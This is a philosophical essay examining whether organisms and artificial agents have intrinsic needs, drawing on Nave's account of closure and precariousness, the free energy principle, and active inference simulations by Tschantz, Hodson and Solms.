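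Nave contrasts this with a pendulum. A physicist can work out in advance every combination of angle and speed that an ideal pendulum could have while remaining a pendulum. Nave follows the theorists Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman in arguing that nobody could do the same for an organism, because a new gene's effects depend on the organism's other genes and its environment. The third gene is useful only to a bacterium that has the other two, and it could help *E. coli* colonise mammals' guts only once mammals existed.

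She doesn't claim that this development must be random. An observer who could trace every interaction in the world might predict it, though not by studying the bacterium alone. A defender of premise 1 could therefore define the bacterium's state by the positions of all the molecules in and around it. The new gene would then be a new arrangement of molecules, so the list of possible arrangements wouldn't have to change. But a list of every possible arrangement can't identify the states characteristic of *E. coli*, which is what premise 1 is about.

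Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer raised a more general objection in 2022. They argue that the free energy principle leaves out how an organism's past can change which variables and rules describe it. A dog that learns to open the kitchen door has new places to explore, and what it finds there affects what it can learn next. A steady state, with its fixed probabilities, can't represent this kind of development.

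### Layered models and unsettled systems

Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues propose that the free energy principle applies at several timescales. An event that is surprising in one animal's life may be expected for its species. A caterpillar's single change into a butterfly, for example, is repeated in every generation. About 500 species of fish can change sex, and short-horned grasshoppers turn into swarming locusts when enough of them gather. A layered model can account for all these changes because they recur.

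The free energy principle has more trouble with changes that have never happened before. When Nave's great-grandmother was born, nobody could have been several miles above the Atlantic, but this became quite ordinary during her lifetime, so the range of human possibilities changed within a single human life. Nave also objects that defenders can't simply choose whichever timescale makes the principle true.

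Matteo Colombo, who reviewed Nave's book for the BJPS Review of Books in 2025, and Patricia Palacios identified a related problem in 2021. An individual's behaviour might take arbitrarily long to match the average for its kind, and the individual could die before then. For example, a model of every way that dogs have lived may be accurate about dogs in general but of little use for predicting what one particular dog will do or need this year.

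Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese defend the principle against the objection from history by pointing out that free energy models can describe systems that never settle into one state. Such a system may stay near one pattern for a while, then move to another. This describes a dog, which sleeps, hunts and plays, better than a single resting point would. But moving among a known set of patterns is different from acquiring a new one. The path-based version of the principle has a similar limit, because a modeller still has to choose the variables before assigning probabilities to paths.

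These replies show that the principle can describe much more change than a pendulum's return to rest. A modeller could add lactose digestion to the model after the bacterium acquired the gene for it, and the new model might predict its behaviour very well. But that wouldn't show that the bacterium had survived by staying within the states of the old model, as premise 1 implies.

### Flames, storms and frozen frogs

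Nave's own account faces the problem that organisms aren't the only things that exist by acting. A candle flame melts and vaporises wax, and the vapour burns, producing the heat that melts more. In a hurricane, rising moist air releases heat as its water condenses, which makes more air rise. Both the flame and the hurricane disappear when this activity stops. If existing by acting were enough for having needs, a flame would need wax in the same sense that a dog needs food.

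Closure of constraints is supposed to exclude such cases. A flame helps to maintain the flow of air and vapour that feeds it, but it doesn't rebuild the wick, which also channels that flow. Proponents can say the flame is a single structure that sustains itself, not a set of structures that produce one another. The hurricane is less clear, because its warm centre helps to drive the winds around it, and those winds bring in the moist air that keeps the centre warm. The hurricane may qualify if the centre and the winds count as two constraints, but not if they count as a single structure. It would be odd if this choice determined whether something has needs.

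Markov blankets had a similar weakness, because a modeller could draw them in different places. Closure is less arbitrary, since one can investigate which structures keep each other going. But those structures may extend beyond a single organism. Nave notes that gut bacteria make the vitamin K that mammals use to form blood clots, and that animals raised without such bacteria can have nutritional demands up to 30% higher. The bacteria depend on the animal for food and shelter. The dog has closure by itself, but the dog and its bacteria together may have it too, in which case there could be needs at both levels.

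Other organisms raise the opposite problem, because they can stop being active without ceasing to exist. Some bacteria form spores that can last for thousands of years, and Alaskan wood frogs can spend up to seven months frozen solid. Nave uses these cases against the free energy principle, since being frozen is extremely stable but that doesn't make it good for an organism. They also count against Jonas's claim that an organism has to stay active to exist. A frozen frog's parts stay in place without its activity and work again when it thaws, much like the control centre's parts after a blackout.

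Don Larson, who studies these frogs, describes them as "essentially dead" as whole organisms while frozen. Yet people would normally say that the frog survived the winter, not that it died and came back to life. A better reply would restrict the claim to active organisms. Once the frog thaws, it has to start rebuilding itself again or it will decay, whereas the control centre can run without ever rebuilding itself. On this version, an organism's needs can be suspended, and it can enter and leave a precarious state.

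### From dependence to need

Even if closure does separate organisms from flames and storms, it still has to explain why decay gives a dog needs and not merely conditions it depends on. Nave says that a bacterium's need to rebuild itself has nothing to do with us. Its dependence on food has nothing to do with us, but the same is true of a flame's dependence on wax. Barandiaran and Rama describe the general difficulty in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. Intentional behaviour can succeed or fail, so it must have some standard to meet, but science deals in facts and can't easily account for such standards.

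Closure partly answers the question. In the simple cell, the enzyme helps to maintain the membrane, and the cell can make more enzyme only because the membrane is there. What the enzyme does therefore helps to explain why the cell has it. We can say what the enzyme is *for* without mentioning a designer or an owner, and if it stops doing that, it has failed. An iceberg has no parts that exist because of what they contribute to the iceberg, so its melting isn't a failure in this sense. This improves on Hohwy's argument, which derived a standard for inference but not for survival.

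The standard is crude, however, because a cell either produces itself or doesn't, and once it has stopped, it is too late to act. Di Paolo pointed this out in 2005 and added a second condition, *adaptivity*, the ability to respond to whether one is moving toward or away from breakdown. A bacterium that swims away from a poison before the poison destroys it is adaptive. Researchers can test for this by adding a harmful chemical and observing what the bacterium does. With adaptivity, an organism's situation can be better or worse while it is still alive.

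Even together, these conditions may not add up to intrinsic need, which requires that continuing to exist matters for the system itself. Nave thinks a bacterium probably can't care whether it survives, but that it has something it could, in principle, learn to care about. Her account therefore identifies what an organism might care about but doesn't explain its ability to care. A bacterium may already have intrinsic needs if something can be good or bad for a creature without feelings, but it probably doesn't if things can matter only to a creature with experiences. Facts about enzymes and membranes don't settle which of these views is right.

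A further difficulty is that organisms don't always act to preserve themselves. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Evolution can explain the sting, because stinging protects the bee's relatives in the hive, but closure explains it less well if the goal of the bee's activity is its own existence. A defender could locate the goal in the hive, or allow that organisms have goals besides survival. Either way, knowing the conditions for an organism's existence wouldn't be enough to identify its goals.

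### Machines that rebuild themselves

Nave says that closure could occur in chemicals other than those of familiar organisms, as long as real flows of matter and energy rebuild the structures that channel them. A laboratory-made cell that produced its own enzymes and membrane would qualify, even though somebody had designed it.

A simulation of that cell would not. Nave compares it with the walls of a house in a video game, which can't support a real roof however detailed they are. She follows the philosopher Margaret Boden, who argued in 1999 that a purely virtual being has no metabolism because it has no body to maintain. The computer running the simulation has physical parts, but the simulated enzymes don't repair them. A language model that described a cell's chemistry perfectly would be no closer to having needs of this kind.

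A physical machine is harder to exclude. Nave says that the control centre would not care about its supply even if it had access to every power line in the world, the most sophisticated predictive algorithms and a voice for singing about its feelings. This follows from her account because none of these additions would change what keeps its parts in existence. But suppose the grid also powered automated factories that made new wires, transistors and spare parts for the factories themselves, and that all these parts corroded within a year unless the factories replaced them. A month's blackout would do limited damage, but after two years there would be nothing left to restart. The current would help maintain the structures that channel it, so the grid would have closure of constraints. If it cut the supply to some towns whenever its factories fell behind on repairs, it would also have something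 like adaptivity.

Nave could also require that the breakdown of a system's parts release energy that helps power their replacement, as she says it does in a cell. Corroded wires give the grid no useful energy, so this condition would exclude the grid as described. But it isn't obvious why the source of the energy for repairs should decide whether the repairs matter to the system. Engineers might also be able to meet the condition, for instance by making parts that the grid could burn as fuel when they wore out. They would ordinarily avoid such unstable parts, as Nave observes, although some researchers have proposed making machines perishable on purpose.

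Her account therefore gives a reason to deny that today's control centre has needs, but engineers could remove that reason. Someone who accepts the account would have to grant that the rebuilt grid might need its current much as a bacterium needs food. Someone who still thinks a blackout would matter only to the grid's customers must either find another difference between the grid and the bacterium or doubt that starvation matters to the bacterium.

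## Artificial agents given needs through active inference

The agents that researchers have so far given "needs" through active inference exist in computer simulations. A programmer decides what each agent seeks and, in some cases, what kills it.

### A simulated bacterium

In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) simulated a bacterium that looks for the source of a chemical. At each step, it senses a positive gradient if it is facing the source and a negative one if it is facing away. It can then run, moving one unit forward, or tumble, turning in a random direction. Real *E. coli* move in a similar way, but Tschantz and colleagues don't offer their model as realistic biology.

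The agent starts with random beliefs about how running and tumbling change the gradient, and has to learn their real effects. Its programmers gave it a prior preference for positive gradients. It chooses each action by the expected free energy one step ahead, so it values both positive gradients and information about what its actions do.

Tschantz and colleagues compared this agent with one that pursued only its preference, one that sought only information, and one that acted at random. After a period of learning, they placed each agent 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps without further learning. All the agents used expected free energy in this test, so any difference between them had to come from what they had learned. The agents that had also used expected free energy while learning consistently finished close to the source, and they needed less learning than the others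 to do so.

The agents that had pursued only their preference did worst. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of them still couldn't get 50 units closer to the source, whereas every agent of the other three kinds could. One that failed had come to believe that tumbling was the best way to sense a positive gradient, even when it was already facing the source. It kept tumbling, so it never found out that it was wrong. Tschantz and colleagues then gave a mistaken model to an agent that used expected free energy. It tumbled at first because it expected tumbling to lead to more positive gradients. The more it tumbled, the less it had left to learn from tumbling, and after about 900 steps, running scored better overall. The agent then ran and learned that running kept the gradient positive.

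This is good evidence that curiosity can help an agent get what it prefers, but the programmers supplied the preference. In another experiment, they reversed this preference so the agents preferred negative gradients. Using the same algorithm, the agents then favoured runs away from the source and learned more about those runs.

The reversal didn't harm these agents. The simulated bacterium has a target but doesn't need to reach it, because it has no store of energy and can't die. One that swims away from the chemical lasts as long as one that finds it.

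A living bacterium would starve if it always swam away from food. According to *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, a bacterium's core priors set the range of energy and chemical content in which its metabolism works well, and evolution has encoded them in its genome. *Born to act* argues that a bacterium still has no desires, because its sensors drive its motor directly and it can't put off acting. If so, the real bacterium needs food without desiring it, unlike the simulated one, which has something like a desire but no need.

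### Food, water and sleep

Mark Solms, a neuroscientist at the University of Cape Town, and his collaborators have developed an agent that can die in simulation. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) describes an early version, which lives on a grid of 100 squares and has to find food, water and a place to sleep.

The locations of all three depend on the season, and at each step there is a 5% chance that the next season begins. The agent can see the season only from a hill in the middle of the grid, and it can't see where anything else is from there, so it has to learn a separate map for each season. It can also infer the season from what it finds elsewhere. For example, if food is missing from its winter location, winter has probably ended.

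Three timers count the steps since the agent last ate, drank and slept. The agent dies and the trial ends if the food timer reaches 22, the water timer reaches 20 or the sleep timer reaches 25. Otherwise the trial ends after 100 steps. The limits apply separately, so plenty of one resource can't make up for a lack of another. An agent that ate two steps ago and slept three steps ago still dies if it hasn't drunk for 20.

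Hodson and colleagues gave an empty square a value of −1 and each resource a value equal to its timer, so water is worth more to a thirsty agent. Once any timer reaches its limit, every observation has a value of −500. The agent's preferences therefore depend on its condition, which depends on what it has done.

The −500 that the programmers chose keeps the agent away from death only if it works as a penalty and isn't converted into a probability. Suppose the timers for food, water and sleep stand at 10, 12 and 5. If we convert the values into probabilities that add up to one, an empty square has a surprisal of 13.1 nats. After death, all four possible observations have the same value, so the same conversion gives each a probability of a quarter and a surprisal of only 1.4 nats. An agent that simply avoided surprisal would therefore prefer being dead to standing on an empty square.

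Hodson and colleagues compared four planners on this grid. The first, sophisticated inference, is the recursive form of active inference. The second, sophisticated learning, is their new method, which also works out how its maps would change along each possible path and how later observations would change its interpretation of earlier ones. The third, a Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learner, also updates its maps as it plans ahead, but values information only as a way to get reward. The fourth is the third with a bonus for exploring. Hodson and colleagues ran each planner through 120 consecutive trials, keeping its maps between trials, and repeated this 2,000 times.

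| Planner | Average steps survived by the end of the first 20 trials | Average steps survived at trial 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| The same with an exploration bonus | 24.9 | 27.6 |

At trial 40, sophisticated learning survived about 8% longer than sophisticated inference and 35% longer than the ordinary reinforcement learner. The reinforcement learners did slightly better in the first five trials, however, probably because curiosity led the active inference agents to spend more time visiting the hill. When Hodson and colleagues gave the planners complete knowledge of the grid, reinforcement learning again did better than sophisticated inference, which still visited the hill more often than necessary.

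All four planners faced the same timers and penalty. If a timer with a fatal limit counts as a need, the reinforcement learners have the same three needs as the active inference agents. The "needs" in this experiment come from the simulated world, and active inference affects only how well an agent meets them.

### A body the agent can only infer

The agent in the early version has direct access to its exact levels of hunger, thirst and fatigue. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) removed this access in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*. One program now simulates the environment and another simulates the agent's body, and only these programs hold the true states of both. At each step they send the agent a limited set of observations, and the agent sends back an action. These observations and actions form its Markov blanket. The agent therefore has to infer the state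 of its own body, just as it infers the state of its environment.

This agent also has three needs, and Solms and colleagues give a reason for keeping them separate. An animal in a burning building is both too hot and short of oxygen. If each problem rates 8 out of 10 and the two are added into a total need of 16 out of 20, the animal could lower its total by moving away from the flames, but still suffocate. The agent must still use a single score to choose its actions, but it calculates that score from a model in which each need has its own requirements.

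The score is expected free energy. The agent prioritizes whichever need, if met, would most increase its confidence that it will survive. The choice depends on its other needs and on what it expects to find around it now and later. Solms and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who feels a full bladder only at the end of a long lecture, when they can do something about it. Similarly, an agent that is slightly more thirsty than hungry might eat first if food is close and water is far away. The agent then chooses a plan for the need it has prioritized and adjusts the plan as results come in, while routine responses take care of the other two.

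Solms and colleagues want to know whether such an agent could have feelings. They discuss an animal test called hedonic place preference. Zebrafish will return to a place where they received a drug such as cocaine, although the drug doesn't nourish them. Many scientists take this as a sign that the fish like how the drug feels. For the artificial agent, the equivalent would be a resource that produces the same signals as one that used to meet a need, but without meeting that need.

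The paper predicts that the agent would keep returning to the useless resource because it would wrongly infer that the resource was helping. Eventually the unmet need would grow strong enough to outweigh the misleading signals, and the agent would realise its mistake. The paper reports no experiment that tests this prediction.

Solms and colleagues don't think passing the test would settle the matter. An agent with a faulty sensor that registered the useless resource as nutritious would also pass, without any uncertainty about its condition, and would soon run out of fuel. So they base their argument on the mechanism. Their agent's estimate of its body's condition can differ from the real condition, and they regard this estimate as the agent's own point of view.

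### Something to lose

Solms and colleagues claim that their agent has goals of its own and "skin in the game". They say language models have no such stakes, because a false answer doesn't affect a model's survival. Their agent, they argue, "moves toward its own oblivion" when it makes a wrong inference about its needs.

Solms's agent bases all its decisions on its three needs, while a language model predicts text. But the agent's stakes come from the simulation. A programmer could, in an afternoon, connect a language model to the grid, describe its timers to it in words, and end the session whenever one ran out. A wrong answer could then end the session, just as a wrong inference can end a trial for Solms's agent. Either this is enough to give the language model something to lose, or Solms's agent needs something more as well.

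The programmers also chose the conditions of death. Hodson and colleagues say they set the limits "heuristically", to give the agents enough time to learn but not enough to wait in one place until the right season returned. These are sensible reasons for an experimental design, but they are based on what the researchers wanted to measure, not on what the agent is made of.

Suppose a programmer reverses the agent's preferences, so that it avoids food, water and sleep and gives running out a value of +500. The planner works exactly as before, but the water timer now ends the trial after 20 steps. Unlike the simulated bacterium, this agent depends on something that its preferences don't determine, so its preferences can fail to match what keeps it going.

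But the programmer can change this dependence just as easily. If the limit for water is 2,000 steps instead of 20, the agent no longer needs water in a trial of 100 steps, although its planner and preferences are the same. Freeing a dog from its need for water would require rebuilding its cells.

The agent also loses little when it dies. In the early version, it keeps its maps for the next trial, so it can die dozens of times in one run of the experiment and get better at staying alive. Hodson and colleagues designed it this way to measure learning. Even if they deleted the maps at each death, anyone with a backup could restore the agent exactly as it was.

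Solms and colleagues anticipate the objection that they programmed the agent's rewards in advance. They reply that evolution programmed animals too, and that one could also describe human addiction as a hijacked reward signal. They consider it unreasonable to demand a mechanism that no program of any kind produced. They make this reply to defend the idea that their agent might have feelings, but it applies equally to needs.

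It is a good argument that a designed goal can be a system's own. A cell made in a laboratory would have a designer, and it would still die without food. But the dog and the agent still differ. Evolution gave dogs a desire for water because their bodies already required it, and dogs that didn't want water died. Hodson and colleagues wrote both the agent's desire and its requirement, and they could have written a different requirement without changing anything physical.

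### Simulated and physical upkeep

Solms and colleagues cite Anil Seth, who co-authored the bacterium simulation paper, for support. Seth defends biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to being alive, against the view that running the right computation is enough. But Solms and colleagues quote him as allowing that "physically embodied robots" could need energy and repair in a way that involves real homeostasis, though not biological homeostasis or self-production. They report that he would call such robots "artificially alive".

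Solms and colleagues take this as a concession, because they think the principles behind it would work in any material. But the passage they quote is about physical robots. A robot's battery runs down and its joints wear out, whereas a number labelled "energy" in a simulation can reach zero without harming the computer. So what Seth allows for robots doesn't extend to an agent with a simulated body. It might apply if Solms's team put the same planner in a robot that had to find its own electricity.

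They also say, in a footnote, that Friston's 2013 paper proves by experiment that engineers can create self-production. That experiment was a simulation, the primordial soup. The soup organised itself but didn't produce itself, because it began and ended with the same subsystems and none of them ever made another.

Mortal computation, a proposal named by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in 2022, would rule out backups. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that any suitable computer can run a copy of it. Hinton imagined cheap hardware in which every chip is slightly different, so what one chip learns is useful only on that chip and is lost when that chip fails. Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston developed the idea in *Mortal Computation* (2023), using the free energy principle. In their version, what a system computes is inseparable from a perishable body that the system has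 to help maintain.

Hinton's idea alone wouldn't create a need. If nobody can copy a chip's knowledge, that knowledge is lost when the chip is destroyed, but the chip might sit unused in a drawer for ten years and still work perfectly. Ororbia and Friston's version also requires the system's own activity to keep its body going, which is close to what Nave means by precariousness.

The DishBrain cultures that played Pong come close to mortal computation. Whatever they learned was in the connections between particular living cells, so nobody could copy it to another dish, and it was lost when the cells died. But the cells were not artificial, and playing well did not help keep them alive.

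Building such a system from non-living parts is harder. Kiverstein and colleagues said in 2022 that it had proved difficult to design artificial agents that physically produce and maintain themselves. As an alternative, they describe robots whose *habits* maintain themselves. For example, a robot might follow a wall because doing so produces the sensations that trigger more wall-following. The habit fades if something interrupts it for long enough. One could say that the habit needs the wall, but the robot would still exist without the habit.

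In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) assess active inference from outside its research community; Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They ask whether a system can judge how well it is doing, and whether it can do so by its own standards. They think language models can do neither without outside help. A reinforcement learner can judge its behaviour by the reward it leads to, but somebody else defines the reward. They think active inference moves towards standards that belong to the agent, because the agent evaluates its actions by expected surprise. But they conclude that full autonomy, in which the standards come from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized". If they are right, nobody has yet built a non-living mortal computer of the kind Ororbia and Friston describe.

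Rafiee and Sutton's praise for active inference is a little generous in the case of Hodson's agent. Expected surprise depends on the agent's preferences, and Hodson and colleagues wrote those, so the agent no more sets its own standard than a reinforcement learner does. Rafiee and Sutton also ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest it could mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned. The answer matters because a robot can maintain one of these while losing another. For example, it might keep its battery charged while its joints rust, or keep its hardware in perfect repair after someone has erased the skills it learned.

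### Experiments that could tell a need from a target

A warehouse robot that depends on charge and acts to get it might still be following a target its owner set for convenience. A few further experiments would help distinguish such a target from an intrinsic need.

One test for a need is to change the agent's target without changing its body. For example, a researcher could predict what will stop working and when, then reprogram a robot to avoid its charging dock. If nothing fails, as with the simulated bacterium, the target did not reflect a need. If the robot stops, it depended on charge regardless of what it preferred. The researcher should then try to remove that dependence by changing only the software. This is easy for Hodson's agent, whose requirement for water is a number in a program, but impossible for a robot whose motors run on electricity, although the robot could be made to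 use less.

The robot may still depend on charge in the way the National Grid's control centre depends on power, working again once the supply returns. To test whether a machine depends on its own *activity*, one could keep the power on and block only its repairs. An ordinary robot would carry on much as before until something wore out. A machine that constantly has to rebuild itself would soon begin to fall apart, as a cell does if a drug stops it from making proteins. If technicians then took over the repairs and the machine lasted just as long, its parts would need replacing, but it wouldn't have to replace them itself.

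A researcher could test a machine for mortality by saving everything it has learned, destroying it and loading the data into another body. If the new machine behaves the same way, what the old one had learned didn't depend on its particular hardware. This wouldn't show that the old machine had no needs, just as making a perfect copy of a dog wouldn't remove the first dog's need for water.

The useless resource that Solms and colleagues propose would also make a good experiment if they compared three agents with the same body: one that infers its condition from limited signals, one that reads it directly, and one with a faulty sensor. If Solms and colleagues are right, the first should return to the resource for a while and then give up, the second should abandon it immediately, and the third should keep returning until it dies. But all three would depend on the same things, so the experiment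 would show how an agent learns about its needs, not whether it has any.

The hardest test would be to change the agent's body without updating its software. Suppose an engineer fits the warehouse robot with a new battery that is damaged by charging above 80%, but the software still aims for 100%. A robot with a fixed target would ruin the battery. One that monitored its own deterioration might learn to stop at 80%, which would be evidence that it was regulating its condition and not only pursuing a fixed target. But a programmer could also have written in that ability, so success wouldn't prove that the robot's survival matters to it. Failure wouldn't prove that the robot has no needs either, since a dog has needs but will still eat chocolate if it has never been ill from it.
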